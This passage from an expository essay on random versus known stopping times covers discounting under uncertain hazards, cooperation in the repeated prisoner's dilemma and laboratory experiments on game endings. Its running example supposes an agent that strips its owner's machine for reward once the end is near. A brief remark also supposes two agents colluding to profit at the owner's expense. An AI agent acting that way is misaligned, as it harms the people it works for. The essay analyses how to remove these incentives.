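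Learning doesn't weaken the incentive. A program that learns well under the uniform end will learn to strip the machine at step 9.

### An unknown stop chance

An agent that gets only one run can't count how long earlier runs lasted, so it has to start from its prior beliefs. Suppose the owner stops the agent with the same probability after every step, but the agent doesn't know what that probability is. It is 95% confident that h = 0.5 and gives 5% to h = 0.05. Permanent care is worth 1/h, which is 2 steps in one case and 20 in the other, so on average care is worth

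0.95 · 2 + 0.05 · 20 = 2.9.

Stripping the machine earns 3, so the agent does it at once.

The agent in this example strips the machine at step 1, but suppose it had taken care instead and was still running at step 2. Surviving was nearly twice as likely under the low stop chance (95% against 50%), so the agent would raise its belief in h = 0.05 from 1 in 20 to 1 in 11. Care would then be worth 10/11 · 2 + 1/11 · 20, or about 3.6, and the agent would leave the machine alone. After another step, care would be worth about 4.9. The longer the agent survives, the more confident it becomes that it will go on surviving, so after one careful step it would never strip the machine.

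The agent came close to taking care from the start. It would have done so if it had given the low stop chance a probability of more than 1/18, or about 5.6%. At that threshold its average estimate of h is 0.475, far above the limit of 1/3 that applies when the agent knows h. Long runs add so much to the total that a small chance of one can outweigh a near-certainty of stopping soon. An agent that used only its average estimate would get the wrong answer, since 1/0.475 is about 2.1, less than the 3 needed.

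The agent's discount function in this example is a weighted average of two geometric ones, 0.95 · 0.5^(t−1) + 0.05 · 0.95^(t−1). The weights fall quickly at first, when the larger stop chance dominates, and slowly later, when nearly all the remaining weight comes from the smaller one.

Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, used this effect to explain a puzzle in psychology. People and animals appear to discount the near future steeply and the distant future gently, along a curve close to 1/(1 + kt), where t is the delay and k is a constant. Psychologists call this hyperbolic discounting. Sozou worked in continuous time, where an agent with a constant hazard rate λ survives a delay of t with probability e^(−λt). If the agent doesn't know λ, it averages over its beliefs. For beliefs that follow an exponential distribution with mean k,

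∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) · e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt),

with the integral running from 0 to infinity. The hyperbola is therefore what a sensible agent would use if it faced a constant danger of unknown size. Other beliefs give other curves. If λ could be anything from 0 to k with equal probability, the result is (1 − e^(−kt))/(kt).

Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) brought this idea into reinforcement learning in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*. Standard algorithms need a constant discount factor, so the researchers trained one network to estimate values for many discount factors at once and took a weighted average of the estimates. In their test task, Pathworld, the agent makes a single choice between paths. Path number i takes i² steps and gives a reward of i at the end. In every episode, the environment draws a new hazard rate from an exponential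 distribution with mean 0.05, and the agent can't see it.

By Sozou's formula, path i is worth i/(1 + 0.05 · i²), so paths 4 and 5 tie for the best at 2.22. An agent that treated the average hazard rate of 0.05 as the true rate would overestimate the danger of the longer paths and choose path 3, which is worth 2.07.

In the experiment, the hyperbolic estimates had a mean squared error of 0.002, against 0.566 for the best single discount factor. That advantage depends on roughly correct beliefs. When the agent assumed twice the true k, its error was 0.493, and when it assumed half, its error was 0.814, worse than the best single factor. When Fedus and colleagues drew the hazard from a uniform distribution, the hyperbolic agent was only slightly ahead, at 0.235 against 0.266. On Atari games, the method beat a strong baseline on 14 of 19 games. However, an agent that learned the same set of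 values but acted on an ordinary discount factor did about equally well, so the gain probably came from the extra learning task. This isn't surprising, because Atari games don't have a hidden hazard that changes between episodes.

Suppose the agent is so unsure of the stop chance that it thinks every continuation probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely. It then reaches step t with probability 1/t, and care is worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which grows without limit. The first eleven terms already add up to more than 3. So the agent takes care of the machine whatever the price of the parts, even though it sees a 50% chance of being stopped after step 1. Mandal and colleagues exclude this case by requiring a finite mean, and Fedus and colleagues avoid it by considering only tasks in which values stay finite. An owner shouldn't rely on it either, because a cap on the length of the run makes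 the sum finite, and a sufficiently expensive set of parts then tempts the agent again.

Survival can lower an agent's estimate of its risk even when the true risk is growing. Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, uses a model from demography in which everybody's risk of death rises with age, but people differ in frailty and nobody knows their own. Survivors conclude that they are probably robust. If beliefs about frailty follow an exponential distribution, a person's estimate of their own risk falls with age as long as the true risk grows at a rate below its initial average value. If that average is 0.1 a step, the estimate falls when the true risk grows by 5% a step and rises when it grows by 20%. Similarly, an agent whose owner slowly raises the stop chance could become more careful over time.

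### Changing chances and changing preferences

An agent with a changing stop chance can act differently at different steps without regretting its earlier plans. In the example with the unknown stop chance, the agent could plan at step 1 to take care of the machine at step 2 if it was still intact, and at step 2 it would agree with that plan. Halevy proves that, whatever the pattern of survival probabilities, an agent that updates its beliefs correctly keeps to its original plan if and only if its pure impatience (its preference for earlier reward apart from any risk) follows a constant discount factor.

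The agent has to learn from its own survival. Suppose the tools for stripping the machine arrive only at step 2, so everyone takes care at step 1. An agent that restarted the same discount function at each step would again value care at 2.9 at step 2, and would strip the machine even though it had planned at step 1 not to. This agent uses the same weights as the agent that learns from survival, but it applies them as a fixed taste for early rewards, so its preferences change over time.

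Gan, Hennes and colleagues (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting*, give an example of changing preferences. An agent can receive a reward of 100 at step 3 or 110 at step 4. At step 0 its discount factor is 0.95, which makes the 100 worth 85.7 and the 110 worth 89.6, so it plans to wait for the larger reward. At step 1 its discount factor drops to 0.75 for all future delays. The 100 is now worth 56.3 and the 110 only 46.4, so the agent abandons its plan.

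Another agent has no impatience and expects a continuation probability of 0.95 at step 0 and 0.75 at every later step. Its risk of being stopped also rises at step 1. But at step 0 it already knows that waiting from step 3 to step 4 carries a 25% risk, so 110 at step 4 is worth only 82.5 at step 3. It therefore chooses 100 at step 3 from the start and never changes its mind. If it learned of the higher risk only at step 1, it would change its plan, but only because it had new information.

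An agent whose preferences change can't count on itself to carry out its plans, so Gan and colleagues treat each step as a separate player with its own discount factor. Each player does what is best for itself, given what the later players will do. In one of their examples, the player at step 0 has a discount factor of 0.1 and would most like to stay in the starting state. But all later players have a factor of 0.8 and would immediately leave for a state that gives no reward at the next step. The first player anticipates this and moves somewhere else, getting a reward of 4 now and 3 at every later step. A player with a constant factor of 0.1 or 0.8 would not have made that move from the starting state.

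A stable set of choices of this kind always exists, but finding one can be very hard. Gan and colleagues prove that deciding whether any such set begins with a given action is EXPTIME-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time in every case. With a constant discount factor, finding the best policy takes only polynomial time.

The two kinds of agent are hard to tell apart in a survey. People often prefer $20 now to $50 in three weeks, but prefer $50 in three years and three weeks to $20 in three years. An impulsive person would answer this way, and so would a sensible person who thinks that promises that fail mostly fail early. Only asking them again three years later would separate the two, and Halevy notes that all the experiments he knew of had asked their questions on a single date.

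### When only the mean is known

An owner may know little more than the average length of a run. The known end at step 10 and the die with a stop chance of 1/10 had the same mean but opposite results for the machine. Iida and Mori found that the spread of the stopping time also matters in an inventory problem. In their model, a shop decides how much to order of a product that could be withdrawn at any time, after three periods on average. As the standard deviation rose from 0.6 to 1.0 times the mean, the best first order fell from 8 units to 5, because an early withdrawal became more likely.

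The mean still gives some protection. At most t − 1 of the expected steps come before step t, so with a mean of T steps, m(t) is at least T + 1 − t. With a mean of 10, care is therefore worth at least 3 through step 8, whatever the distribution, and an agent that knows the distribution gains nothing by stripping the machine before step 9. The guarantee does not extend to step 9. If the agent is sure to reach step 9 and then faces a one-half chance of stopping after each step, the mean is still 10, but the agent strips the machine at step 9.

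Chatterjee and Doyen (2024), in *Stochastic Processes with Expected Stopping Time*, ask what total a fixed plan is sure to deliver if the distribution could be anything with mean T. Let u(n) be the plan's expected total when the run stops after step n. They use an earlier result that it is enough to consider distributions with only two possible stopping times, a before the mean and b after it. Such a distribution gives the plan

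u(a) + (T − a)/(b − a) · (u(b) − u(a)),

and the guaranteed total is the lowest value this can take, or approach, over all choices of a and b. On a graph of u(n), this is the height at T of the highest straight line that passes through or below all the points.

For permanent care, u(n) = n is a straight line, so the agent expects exactly 10 under every distribution with a mean of 10. The plan of taking care for nine steps and stripping at the tenth earns 12 if the run is known to end there, but it guarantees only 1. If 99% of runs stop after step 1 and the rest after step 901, the mean is still 10 and the plan earns 1.11 on average. More extreme distributions bring that average as close to 1 as one likes. Stripping at once guarantees 3. No plan can guarantee more than 10, because the stops might come from a die with h = 1/10, and no plan earns more than permanent care against that die. An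 agent that prepares for the worst distribution with a mean of 10 should therefore plan to take care of the machine forever.

But if the agent reconsiders at step 9, it may reverse this plan. By then the known mean guarantees an average of only two more steps, so care guarantees 2 and stripping guarantees 3. So a cautious agent can abandon its plan near the end even though its preferences haven't changed and it has learned nothing except that it is still running. To avoid this, it has to commit to the plan it made at the start.

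The guarantee is easy to compute for the machine because u(n) has a simple shape. When the rewards come from a system that moves at random between states, Chatterjee and Doyen show that deciding whether the guarantee lies below a given number is as hard as the Positivity problem, which asks whether some power of a given integer matrix has a positive number in a particular position. Nobody knows whether an algorithm can always answer that question. An algorithm can approximate the guarantee to any desired accuracy, but its running time grows exponentially with the size of the system. If an agent also chooses actions, the best policy may need unlimited memory, whereas it needs none when the chance of stopping is known and the same at every step.

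## How an uncertain end can sustain cooperation

An agent that faces a random end takes care of the machine because it will probably need the machine again. Two agents that interact over many rounds have another reason to think about the next round, because each can respond to what the other has done. Game theorists study this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Here, one player's payoffs reuse the numbers from the machine example.

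| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 1 | −2 |
| Player defects | 3 | 0 |

Defecting earns a player 2 more than cooperating, whatever the partner does. Two players who meet only once therefore both defect and get 0, although each would have got 1 if both had cooperated.

### A last round that everybody knows

Suppose the two play ten rounds and both know it. In round 10, no later round can reward cooperation, so both defect. In round 9, each knows the partner will defect in round 10 whatever happens now. Cooperating would earn nothing in return, so both defect again. The same reasoning applies to round 8, and so on back to round 1. Each player ends up with 0 instead of 10. Embrey, Frechette and Yuksel (2017) call this the unraveling of cooperation.

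With the machine, the known end led the agent to behave badly only at the last step, because until then it had to keep the machine intact. In the dilemma, nothing a player does in round 9 changes what it can get in round 10, so defection in the last round leads to defection in every earlier round.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. A subgame perfect equilibrium must also pass this test after every possible history, which rules out threats players would not want to carry out. When a prisoner's dilemma is repeated a fixed, known number of times, the players defect in every round in any equilibrium. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, call this the classic example of how a finite length can shrink the set of equilibria.

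### The cooperation threshold

Now let a die decide after each round whether the game goes on, so that the continuation probability γ is 5/6. Both players follow a strategy called grim trigger: cooperate until somebody defects, then defect in every later round. Write b for the payoff from betraying a cooperating partner (the temptation), c for mutual cooperation and d for mutual defection. If both keep cooperating, each expects

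c + γc + γ²c + ... = c/(1 − γ).

A player who defects gets b once and d in every later round, which is worth

b + γd + γ²d + ... = b + γd/(1 − γ).

Cooperating is at least as good if the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − γ gives c ≥ (1 − γ)b + γd, and rearranging gives the threshold

γ ≥ (b − c)/(b − d).

Because the die gives the game the same chance of ending after every round, the comparison is the same in every round the players reach, so waiting to defect doesn't help. The threat is also credible because once somebody has defected, each player expects the other to defect from then on, and the best reply is to defect as well.

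In the example, γ must be at least (3 − 1)/(3 − 0) = 2/3, so the chance of stopping after each round can be at most 1/3. With the die, cooperation is worth 6 and a betrayal 3, so the players cooperate. If they toss a coin after each round instead, cooperation is worth only 2, and grim trigger fails to sustain it. The threshold is the same as for the machine because a partner who defects forever leaves the betrayer with 3 once and then nothing, the same payoffs as stripping the machine.

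No harsher threat would lower this threshold, because a player can always get at least 0 a round by defecting. But a milder threat can be enough. With the die, a player gains 2 by betraying and loses 1 in each round of mutual defection. If both players defect for three rounds after a betrayal and then return to cooperation, the betrayer's expected loss is 5/6 + 25/36 + 125/216, or about 2.1, which is just enough to outweigh the gain. Players who sometimes make mistakes would do better with the milder threat, since under grim trigger a single mistake ends cooperation for good.

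The threshold doesn't depend on the payoff of −2 for cooperating alone, because it applies when the partner is certain to play grim trigger. Suppose a player believes this only with probability p, and thinks that the partner otherwise always defects. With the die, playing grim trigger is worth 6p − 2(1 − p) and always defecting is worth 3p, so the player needs p to be at least 2/5 to cooperate. This minimum falls to 2/9 with a stop chance of 1/10, and rises to 1 at the threshold of 1/3, where cooperation is possible only if each player is certain that the other is playing grim trigger.

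### What the folk theorem allows

Players can use the same kind of threat to sustain many other patterns of play. The folk theorem says that in a game with no last round, if the players discount the future little enough, some equilibrium produces any possible combination of average payoffs that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others can force on them. Fudenberg and Maskin proved this for subgame perfect equilibrium in every two-player game. With more players, they needed a further condition that lets the group reward those who carry out a punishment. The theorem also covers games with a random end, because a constant chance of stopping is equivalent to discounting.

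The payoffs can be very unequal. Suppose both players cooperate for three rounds, only one of them cooperates in the fourth, and then the cycle repeats. If the game has a 1/20 chance of stopping after each round, the favored player expects 29.2 in total and the other 6.1, whereas full cooperation would give them 20 each. The exploited player still follows the pattern because deviating would earn at most 3, followed by permanent mutual defection.

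An uncertain end makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because mutual defection is also an equilibrium at every value of γ. Against a partner who always defects, cooperating loses 2 and gains nothing. Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, remark that patient players can support mutual defection just as easily as cooperation. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example in which permanent defection is the only equilibrium at discount factors below 1/2. At 1/2, cooperation and many other outcomes also become equilibria, but permanent defection remains one. Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, shows that over any finite stretch of an infinitely repeated game, perfect equilibrium rules out almost nothing that an observer might see.

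### Cooperation at other people's expense

Cooperation between the players may leave other people worse off. Selten, Mitzkewitz and Uhlich studied two competing firms in *Duopoly Strategies Programmed by Experienced Players* (1997), which Mitzkewitz (2018) reprints in *Theories of Bounded and Unbounded Rationality in Games of Conflict and Coordination*. Each firm chooses how much to produce, and the price is 300 minus their total output. In the single-period equilibrium, the firms produce 180 units, the price is 120, and they earn 2,501 and 3,501. If they cut output to about 136 units, the price rises to 163.7 and their profits rise to about 3,615 and 4,314.

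The threshold formula gives the continuation probability, γ, that the firms need to sustain the high price. If the first firm breaks the agreement in the most profitable way, it makes about 4,761 in that period, so it needs γ to be at least (4,761 − 3,615)/(4,761 − 2,501), or 0.51. The second firm needs 0.55. If the chance of stopping is at most about 44%, the firms can sustain the high price by threatening to return to the one-period equilibrium.

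The buyers' surplus (what the goods are worth to them minus what they pay) then falls by about 6,900 a period, while the firms gain about 1,900. In theory, a known last period would have protected the buyers, because the firms' agreement would have unraveled. An owner who gives two agents an uncertain end could lose in the same way if the agents can profit together at the owner's expense.

### Games that must end eventually

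Grim trigger relies on there always being a chance of another round. Selten, Mitzkewitz and Uhlich object that no experimenter can guarantee this. A session can't run past the time available, so a stopping probability that is supposed to stay fixed must eventually become 1.

For a single agent, such a cap hardly mattered, because so few runs reached it. It matters much more to two players in a prisoner's dilemma. If both know that round 20 is the last possible one, they will defect if they reach it, so they will also defect in round 19, and so on back to round 1. In theory, a cap at round 1,000 has the same effect, although with the die the chance of getting that far is less than 1 in 10⁷⁹.

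People's behavior is unlikely to depend on such a remote possibility. Selten, Mitzkewitz and Uhlich cite earlier experiments in which people behaved much the same in long finite games as in supposedly infinite ones, apart from an effect at the end. They therefore used twenty periods and told everyone the number. Their 24 students typically programmed strategies that tried to cooperate in the main part of the game and turned uncooperative only in the last one to four periods. The objection is therefore stronger against the standard theory than against using random ends in practice.

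Cooperation can unravel even in a game with no last round. Benoît and Krishna (1998), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, give an example in which mutual cooperation pays 2, mutual defection pays 0, and the continuation probability declines toward 1/2 without ever reaching it. If the temptation, the payoff from defecting against a cooperator, is 5, cooperation requires a continuation probability of at least 3/5. The probability eventually drops below that threshold, so the players defect late in the game, and the earlier rounds unravel as they would before a known end. Permanent defection is the only equilibrium outcome, however slow the decline. If the temptation is 4, the threshold is 1/2, the probability always stays above it, and cooperation can survive. Whether cooperation is possible therefore depends on the payoffs as well as the chances of another round.

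In *Repeated Games with Asymptotically Finite Horizons*, Bernheim and Dasgupta (1995) let the continuation probability fall to zero. In the prisoner's dilemma this always destroys cooperation, because a player still gains at least a fixed amount by betraying the other, while the future becomes worth almost nothing. But some players can cooperate by degrees, as the two firms could by holding back a little output. If they depart from the one-period equilibrium by a small amount x, both gain roughly in proportion to x, while the extra gain from cheating grows only with x². They can therefore keep cooperating, by less and less, as the continuation probability falls.

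Let γ(t) be the probability that round t takes place if round t − 1 did. For games of this kind, with smooth payoffs and a one-period equilibrium that leaves room for improvement, some cooperation is possible if and only if

sum over t of 2^(−t) · ln γ(t)

is finite. The powers of 2 come from the square in the temptation. In round t the temptation, about x(t)², must not exceed the value of cooperating in the next round, about γ(t + 1) · x(t + 1). The largest possible x(t) is therefore a square root of what comes next, and each further square root halves the weight of a later round's logarithm. The condition is surprisingly easy to meet. Continuation probabilities of 1/10, 1/100, 1/1,000 and so on satisfy it. They fail it if the number of zeros doubles every round.

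### When the end is not common knowledge

The unraveling argument requires the length of the game to be common knowledge, which is a stronger condition than both players knowing it. To defect in round 10 of a ten-round game, a player only has to know that it is the last round. To be sure that cooperating in round 9 is pointless, the player must also know that the partner knows this. In round 8, the player must know that the partner knows that the player knows it, and each earlier round adds another level. Common knowledge means that these levels continue without end. If one of them is missing, cooperation can survive even though the game ends at a fixed round and not a random one.

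Private information about the length of the game can be enough to prevent backward induction. Bruttel, Güth and Kamecke (2007), in *Time to Defect*, gave each player a private signal about the number of rounds. In the published version, *Finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments without a commonly known end* (2012), one player's signal is the true number and the other's is five less. Each player considers their own signal equally likely to be the higher or the lower one. A player with the signal 20 therefore knows the game will end after round 20 or round 25. Both players know that there is a last round, and each knows that the other knows this.

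Permanent defection is an equilibrium here, as usual, but so is cooperation until the second-last round. The payoffs in the table above show why. Suppose a player with the signal 20 reaches round 20 and both players have cooperated so far. There are two possibilities.

- The partner's signal is 15. The partner has known since round 16 that round 20 is the last, and defects now. The player gets −2 by cooperating and 0 by defecting.
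- The partner's signal is 25. The partner cooperates now, and five more rounds follow. By cooperating, the player gets 1 now, 1 in each of the next four rounds, and 3 by defecting in round 25, for a total of 8. By defecting now, the player gets 3 and then nothing.

On average, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting 1.5, so the player cooperates. A partner with the signal 15 can count on this and does best by waiting until round 20 to defect. Cooperating in round 19 and defecting in round 20 earns 4, whereas defecting in round 19 would earn 3 and provoke retaliation. Both players therefore cooperate in every round before the last, when the one who knows that it is the last defects.

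The equilibrium depends on beliefs staying at fifty-fifty for every signal. If both players knew that no signal could exceed 100, a player with signal 100 would know when the game ends. Cooperation would then unravel from that signal down through the lower ones, five rounds at a time.

Bruttel and colleagues found that many players cooperated beyond the round indicated by their own signal. This fits the cooperative equilibrium, but people also cooperate in games with a commonly known end, so the finding doesn't establish that the players reasoned this way.

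Neyman (1999), in *Cooperation in Repeated Games When the Number of Stages Is Not Commonly Known*, shows that players can cooperate even when the number of rounds, T, is very nearly common knowledge. In his construction, the players always know T to within a fixed margin. With probability 1 − ε they know it exactly, and this knowledge is mutual to a depth of εT levels. For example, if T is 1,000 and ε is 1%, there is a 99% chance that both players know the exact length and that the chain of one knowing what the other knows runs to ten levels. An earlier version, *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma When the Number of Stages Is Not Commonly Known*, states the general result that every feasible outcome giving each player at least what they could secure alone is close to the outcome of some Nash equilibrium.

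Salmi's *Private Information about the Game Horizon* (2024) applies the idea to deadlines, and its main case is business partners who expect to separate. Each player privately knows a date by which the game must end. Cooperation can survive even if these dates are so closely correlated that the situation is arbitrarily close to common knowledge. This partly answers the objection that every real interaction must end, because a deadline fully undermines cooperation only if the players have common knowledge of when it is.

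### Cooperation before a known end

Players can also cooperate until shortly before a commonly known end if they have some doubt about each other. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) studies two players, here called Ann and Ben, who both know the number of rounds. Ann thinks there is a small probability q that Ben can only play tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying her previous move. Otherwise he is an ordinary self-interested player.

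An ordinary Ben has good reason to imitate tit-for-tat. If he defects after Ann has cooperated, she learns that he is ordinary, and the usual unraveling leads both to defect to the end. With the payoffs in the table, he gains at most 3 from this. If he keeps imitating tit-for-tat, Ann has a reason to cooperate. With n rounds left, she can cooperate until he defects and then defect herself, which is worth at least qn − 2 to her on average. As long as Ben plays tit-for-tat, his total stays within 5 of hers. When many rounds remain, his reputation is therefore worth far more to him than the gain from defecting.

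Kreps and colleagues prove that Ben is sure to play tit-for-tat while more than a certain number of rounds remain. With the payoffs used here, that number is 14/q + 2, or 142 if q is 10%. It doesn't depend on the length of the game, so in a game of 10,000 rounds he plays tit-for-tat for at least the first 9,858. The number of rounds in which either player defects has a similar limit. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that the limits are loose. Even for a partner who is certain to play tit-for-tat, they allow more than a dozen rounds of defection at the end, although the best reply is to defect only in the last round.

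In a long game, then, every equilibrium of this model consists mostly of cooperation, which a random end can't guarantee. This guarantee depends on what the players are unsure about. If each suspects that the other might enjoy mutual cooperation, cooperating until near the end is an equilibrium, but so is defecting. If only one of them has doubts about the other's payoffs, both defect throughout. Fudenberg and Maskin show that an arbitrarily small probability of the right kind of irrationality can support any outcome that the folk theorem allows.

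Ann may even know that Ben is ordinary. As long as he isn't sure that she knows, he will play tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving her, and she will act as if he had succeeded because this earns her more. Cooperation again survives because something, here the fact that Ben is ordinary, is not common knowledge.

Other arrangements work even when the players know which round is last, if they still have something to lose after it. Benoît and Krishna describe a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and defecting against a cooperator gives 5. The players pay into a joint bank account that will hold 8 at the end. If both have cooperated, they share it equally, and if one has defected, the other takes everything. A player who defects in the last round therefore gains 3 but loses 4. Benoît and Krishna suggest that the gold watch some companies give at retirement may serve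 the same purpose. Like the mediator's threat to transfer reward after the final step, the joint account changes the payoffs and leaves the end known.

A game may also have no known end even when each player knows when they will leave it. Benoît and Krishna construct an equilibrium for overlapping generations, in which players retire on different, known dates and successors replace them. Each player gets a run of their favorite outcome toward the end of their career. Anyone who defects before that loses it, because the others stop cooperating for good.

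### How this differs from the case of one agent

An agent that strips the machine destroys its own future reward even if nobody is watching, but a player who betrays a partner loses future reward only if the partner later defects in response. For that to happen, the partner has to find out about the betrayal, meet the player again and have something to withhold. If players get new partners after every round and nobody learns what the others did before, defecting is the best choice whether the continuation probability is 0.1 or 0.999.

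For the same reason, the stop chance that matters is the chance that the relationship ends. Suppose an owner retires each of two players independently with probability 1/5 after every round, and replaces anyone who leaves with a newcomer who knows nothing of the past. A single agent with this stop chance would take care of the machine. But the two players meet again only if both stay, which happens with probability 4/5 · 4/5 = 0.64. Because this is below the threshold of 2/3, the threat of retaliation is too weak, and each player does better by betraying the other.

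## Experiments with random and known endings

Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. In his first tournament every game lasted 200 moves. The entrants knew this, so a program could gain by defecting on move 200. For his second tournament, Axelrod removed this incentive by giving each game a 0.346% chance of ending after every move. At that rate, about half of all games would last more than 200 moves. He drew five lengths from this distribution (63, 77, 151, 156 and 308 moves) and used the same five for every pair of programs. The entrants knew the chance of ending but not the lengths he had drawn.

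Tit-for-tat won both tournaments. This is weak evidence about the effect of the ending, because the field also grew from 14 entries to 62, and the new entrants could study the first tournament's results. To isolate the ending's effect, an experimenter has to vary only the ending.

### Random and known ends of the same expected length

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, credit Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan with introducing random endings to laboratory experiments in 1978. In that experiment, the share of players who cooperated in round 1 rose from 19% to 36% as the continuation probability γ rose from 0.105 to 0.895. In Roth and Murnighan's 1983 follow-up, the share rose from 18% to 37% as γ rose to 0.5, then fell to 29% as γ rose further. Participants in both experiments played against a fixed strategy rather than each other,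 and their pay was not proportional to their points.

Even a steady rise in cooperation with γ would have been hard to interpret, because a higher γ also makes the game longer on average, and people may cooperate more in longer games even when they know which round is last. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), Dal Bó separated the effect of a random ending from the effect of length by comparing randomly ending games with games of the same expected length whose last round was known.

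His 390 participants were students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In half of the sessions, one of them rolled a four-sided die after each round in front of everybody, and the match continued with probability 0, 1/2 or 3/4. These matches last 1, 2 and 4 rounds on average. In the other half, everybody knew that a match would last exactly 1, 2 or 4 rounds. Each student played up to ten matches under each rule, always with a new partner, and Dal Bó arranged the pairs so that nothing a student did in one match could affect the people they met later. He set aside the first three matches under each rule, when most of the learning took place. The remaining ones gave these cooperation rates:

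| Ending | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, γ = 3/4 | 46.2% | 40.8% | 38.8% | 34.6% |
| Known, four rounds | 34.6% | 21.6% | 19.0% | 10.6% |
| Random, γ = 1/2 | 30.9% | 26.1% | 19.9% | 12.5% |
| Known, two rounds | 13.3% | 6.9% | | |
| Known, one round | 10.3% | | | |

In round 1, students facing a random end with γ = 3/4 and students facing a known end after four rounds could both expect to play four rounds, so the gap of 12 percentage points in their cooperation rates came from the kind of ending, not the expected length of the game. By round 4 the gap was 24 points. Students with a known end were then in their last round and cooperated about as rarely as people who play only once. Those with a random end still had four rounds left on average, counting the current one, because each roll of the die gave the same chance of continuing.

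Students might have cooperated more when a die determined the ending only because they overestimated how long they would play. Dal Bó checked this in an additional experiment, in which 93% of participants estimated the length correctly or underestimated it.

Fewer than half of the choices under the random end were cooperative, even in round 1. Cooperation then fell to 27% by round 6 and stayed between 25% and 32% through round 12. In theory, the stop chance gives players no reason to act differently in round 6 than in round 1. Dal Bó attributes part of the fall to retaliation, since players punish a defector by defecting themselves.

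### A small change in the payoffs

Dal Bó also tested whether people respond to the threshold itself. He used two payoff tables. In both, a player who betrayed a cooperator got 100 points and the cooperator got 10. In one table, mutual cooperation paid 65 and mutual defection 35, and in the other they paid 75 and 45. By the threshold formula, grim trigger can sustain cooperation if γ is at least

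(100 − 65)/(100 − 35) = 0.54 in the 65-point table, and
(100 − 75)/(100 − 45) = 0.45 in the 75-point table.

A continuation probability of one half lies between these. In the 65-point table, permanent cooperation is then worth 130 points and a betrayal followed by mutual defection is worth 135. In the 75-point table, cooperation is worth 150 points and betrayal 145. The advantage of cooperating over betraying differs by only 10 points between the tables, or 5 cents for the students.

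At that continuation probability, both players cooperated in 3.2% of rounds with the 65-point table and in 18.8% with the 75-point table. In single-round games, where theory predicts no mutual cooperation with either table, the rates were 3.0% with the 65-point table and 0.3% with the 75-point table. So the students who played with the 75-point table weren't simply more cooperative in general.

This is good evidence that the threshold matters, though probably not because students calculated it. With the 65-point table, but not the 75-point table, the theory also allows equilibria in which one player cooperates while the other defects. Yet these outcomes were nearly as common with the 75-point table (25.5% against 28.6%). Dal Bó suggests that people can more easily tell whether mutual cooperation can last than whether an unequal arrangement can.

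The 18.8% figure is also notable because at least one player defected in about four rounds out of five, even though cooperation was an equilibrium.

### An experiment in which the ending hardly mattered

Normann and Wallace (2004), in *The Impact of the Termination Rule in Cooperation Experiments*, also compared endings and found no significant difference in average cooperation. Their 80 participants, students at Royal Holloway, played in fixed pairs, with ten pairs for each of four endings. One group was told the game would last exactly 22 rounds. Another was told only that it would last at least 22 rounds, and it lasted 28. The last two groups also played at least 22 rounds, after which the game continued with probability 1/6 for one group and 5/6 for the other.

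Mutual cooperation paid 800 points a round, mutual defection 350, and betraying a cooperator 1,000. The threshold continuation probability is therefore 200/650, or 0.31. In theory, players can cooperate throughout if the continuation probability is 5/6. If it is 1/6, they will defect from round 22 on because another round is too unlikely, and by backward induction they will also defect in every earlier round.

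The table shows how often players cooperated. The last column follows from the other two, since each round had 20 choices per group.

| Ending | All 22 rounds | Rounds 1–19 | Rounds 20–22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known, 22 rounds | 41.8% | 44.2% | 27% |
| Unknown, at least 22 rounds | 51.1% | 48.7% | 67% |
| At least 22, then γ = 1/6 | 60.0% | 61.8% | 48% |
| At least 22, then γ = 5/6 | 61.3% | 62.4% | 55% |

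Contrary to the prediction, the two random endings gave almost identical results. Only the group with the known ending cooperated significantly less in rounds 20 to 22 than in earlier rounds. In those rounds, cooperation was at least about twice as common with the other endings as with the known one.

Normann and Wallace conclude that economists may as well use a known end, because it is simple and they can leave the last few rounds out of their analysis. The owner of a machine can't leave out the last round, because that is when the agent strips the machine. The drop in the last three rounds is therefore the more important result for removing end-of-horizon incentives, and it supports the remedy.

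The lack of a clear difference in average cooperation is also weak evidence that the ending had no effect, because cooperation varied widely between pairs. Under the known end, one pair cooperated in all 44 of its choices and another in only one. With ten pairs per group, the 18-point difference between the known end and the random end with γ = 1/6 has a standard error of about 16 points, so the study could easily have missed an effect as large as the one Dal Bó found.

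*The impact of the termination rule on cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma* (Normann and Wallace, 2011), a later version of the work, again reports no significant effect of the ending on average cooperation. It also reports that people cooperated significantly more in games with a longer expected length, an effect that Dal Bó excluded by matching the lengths.

Dal Bó's students faced a chance of stopping after every round, but at Royal Holloway the game could not stop before round 22. A player there in round 5 knew that the partner would have plenty of time to retaliate, however the game ended. To act differently in that round under γ = 1/6 and γ = 5/6, the player would have had to reason back seventeen rounds from round 22. Dal Bó's students also played many short matches and could learn from how they ended, while each Royal Holloway pair played one long game.

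The Royal Holloway group with an unknown length nearly had a hidden end, since its members knew the minimum number of rounds but not the odds of another. Cooperation in this group rose in the last three rounds, but this may be chance, as there were only 60 choices from ten pairs. Experiments of this kind go back at least to Fouraker and Siegel's 1963 work on competing firms, in which an unknown number of rounds led to some cooperation between two firms but none among three. Dal Bó objects that an experimenter who hides the length can't control what players believe about the chance of another round, and that players don't know what their partners believe either. Without knowing those beliefs, nobody can compute a threshold to compare the results with.

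### What people learn from repeated matches

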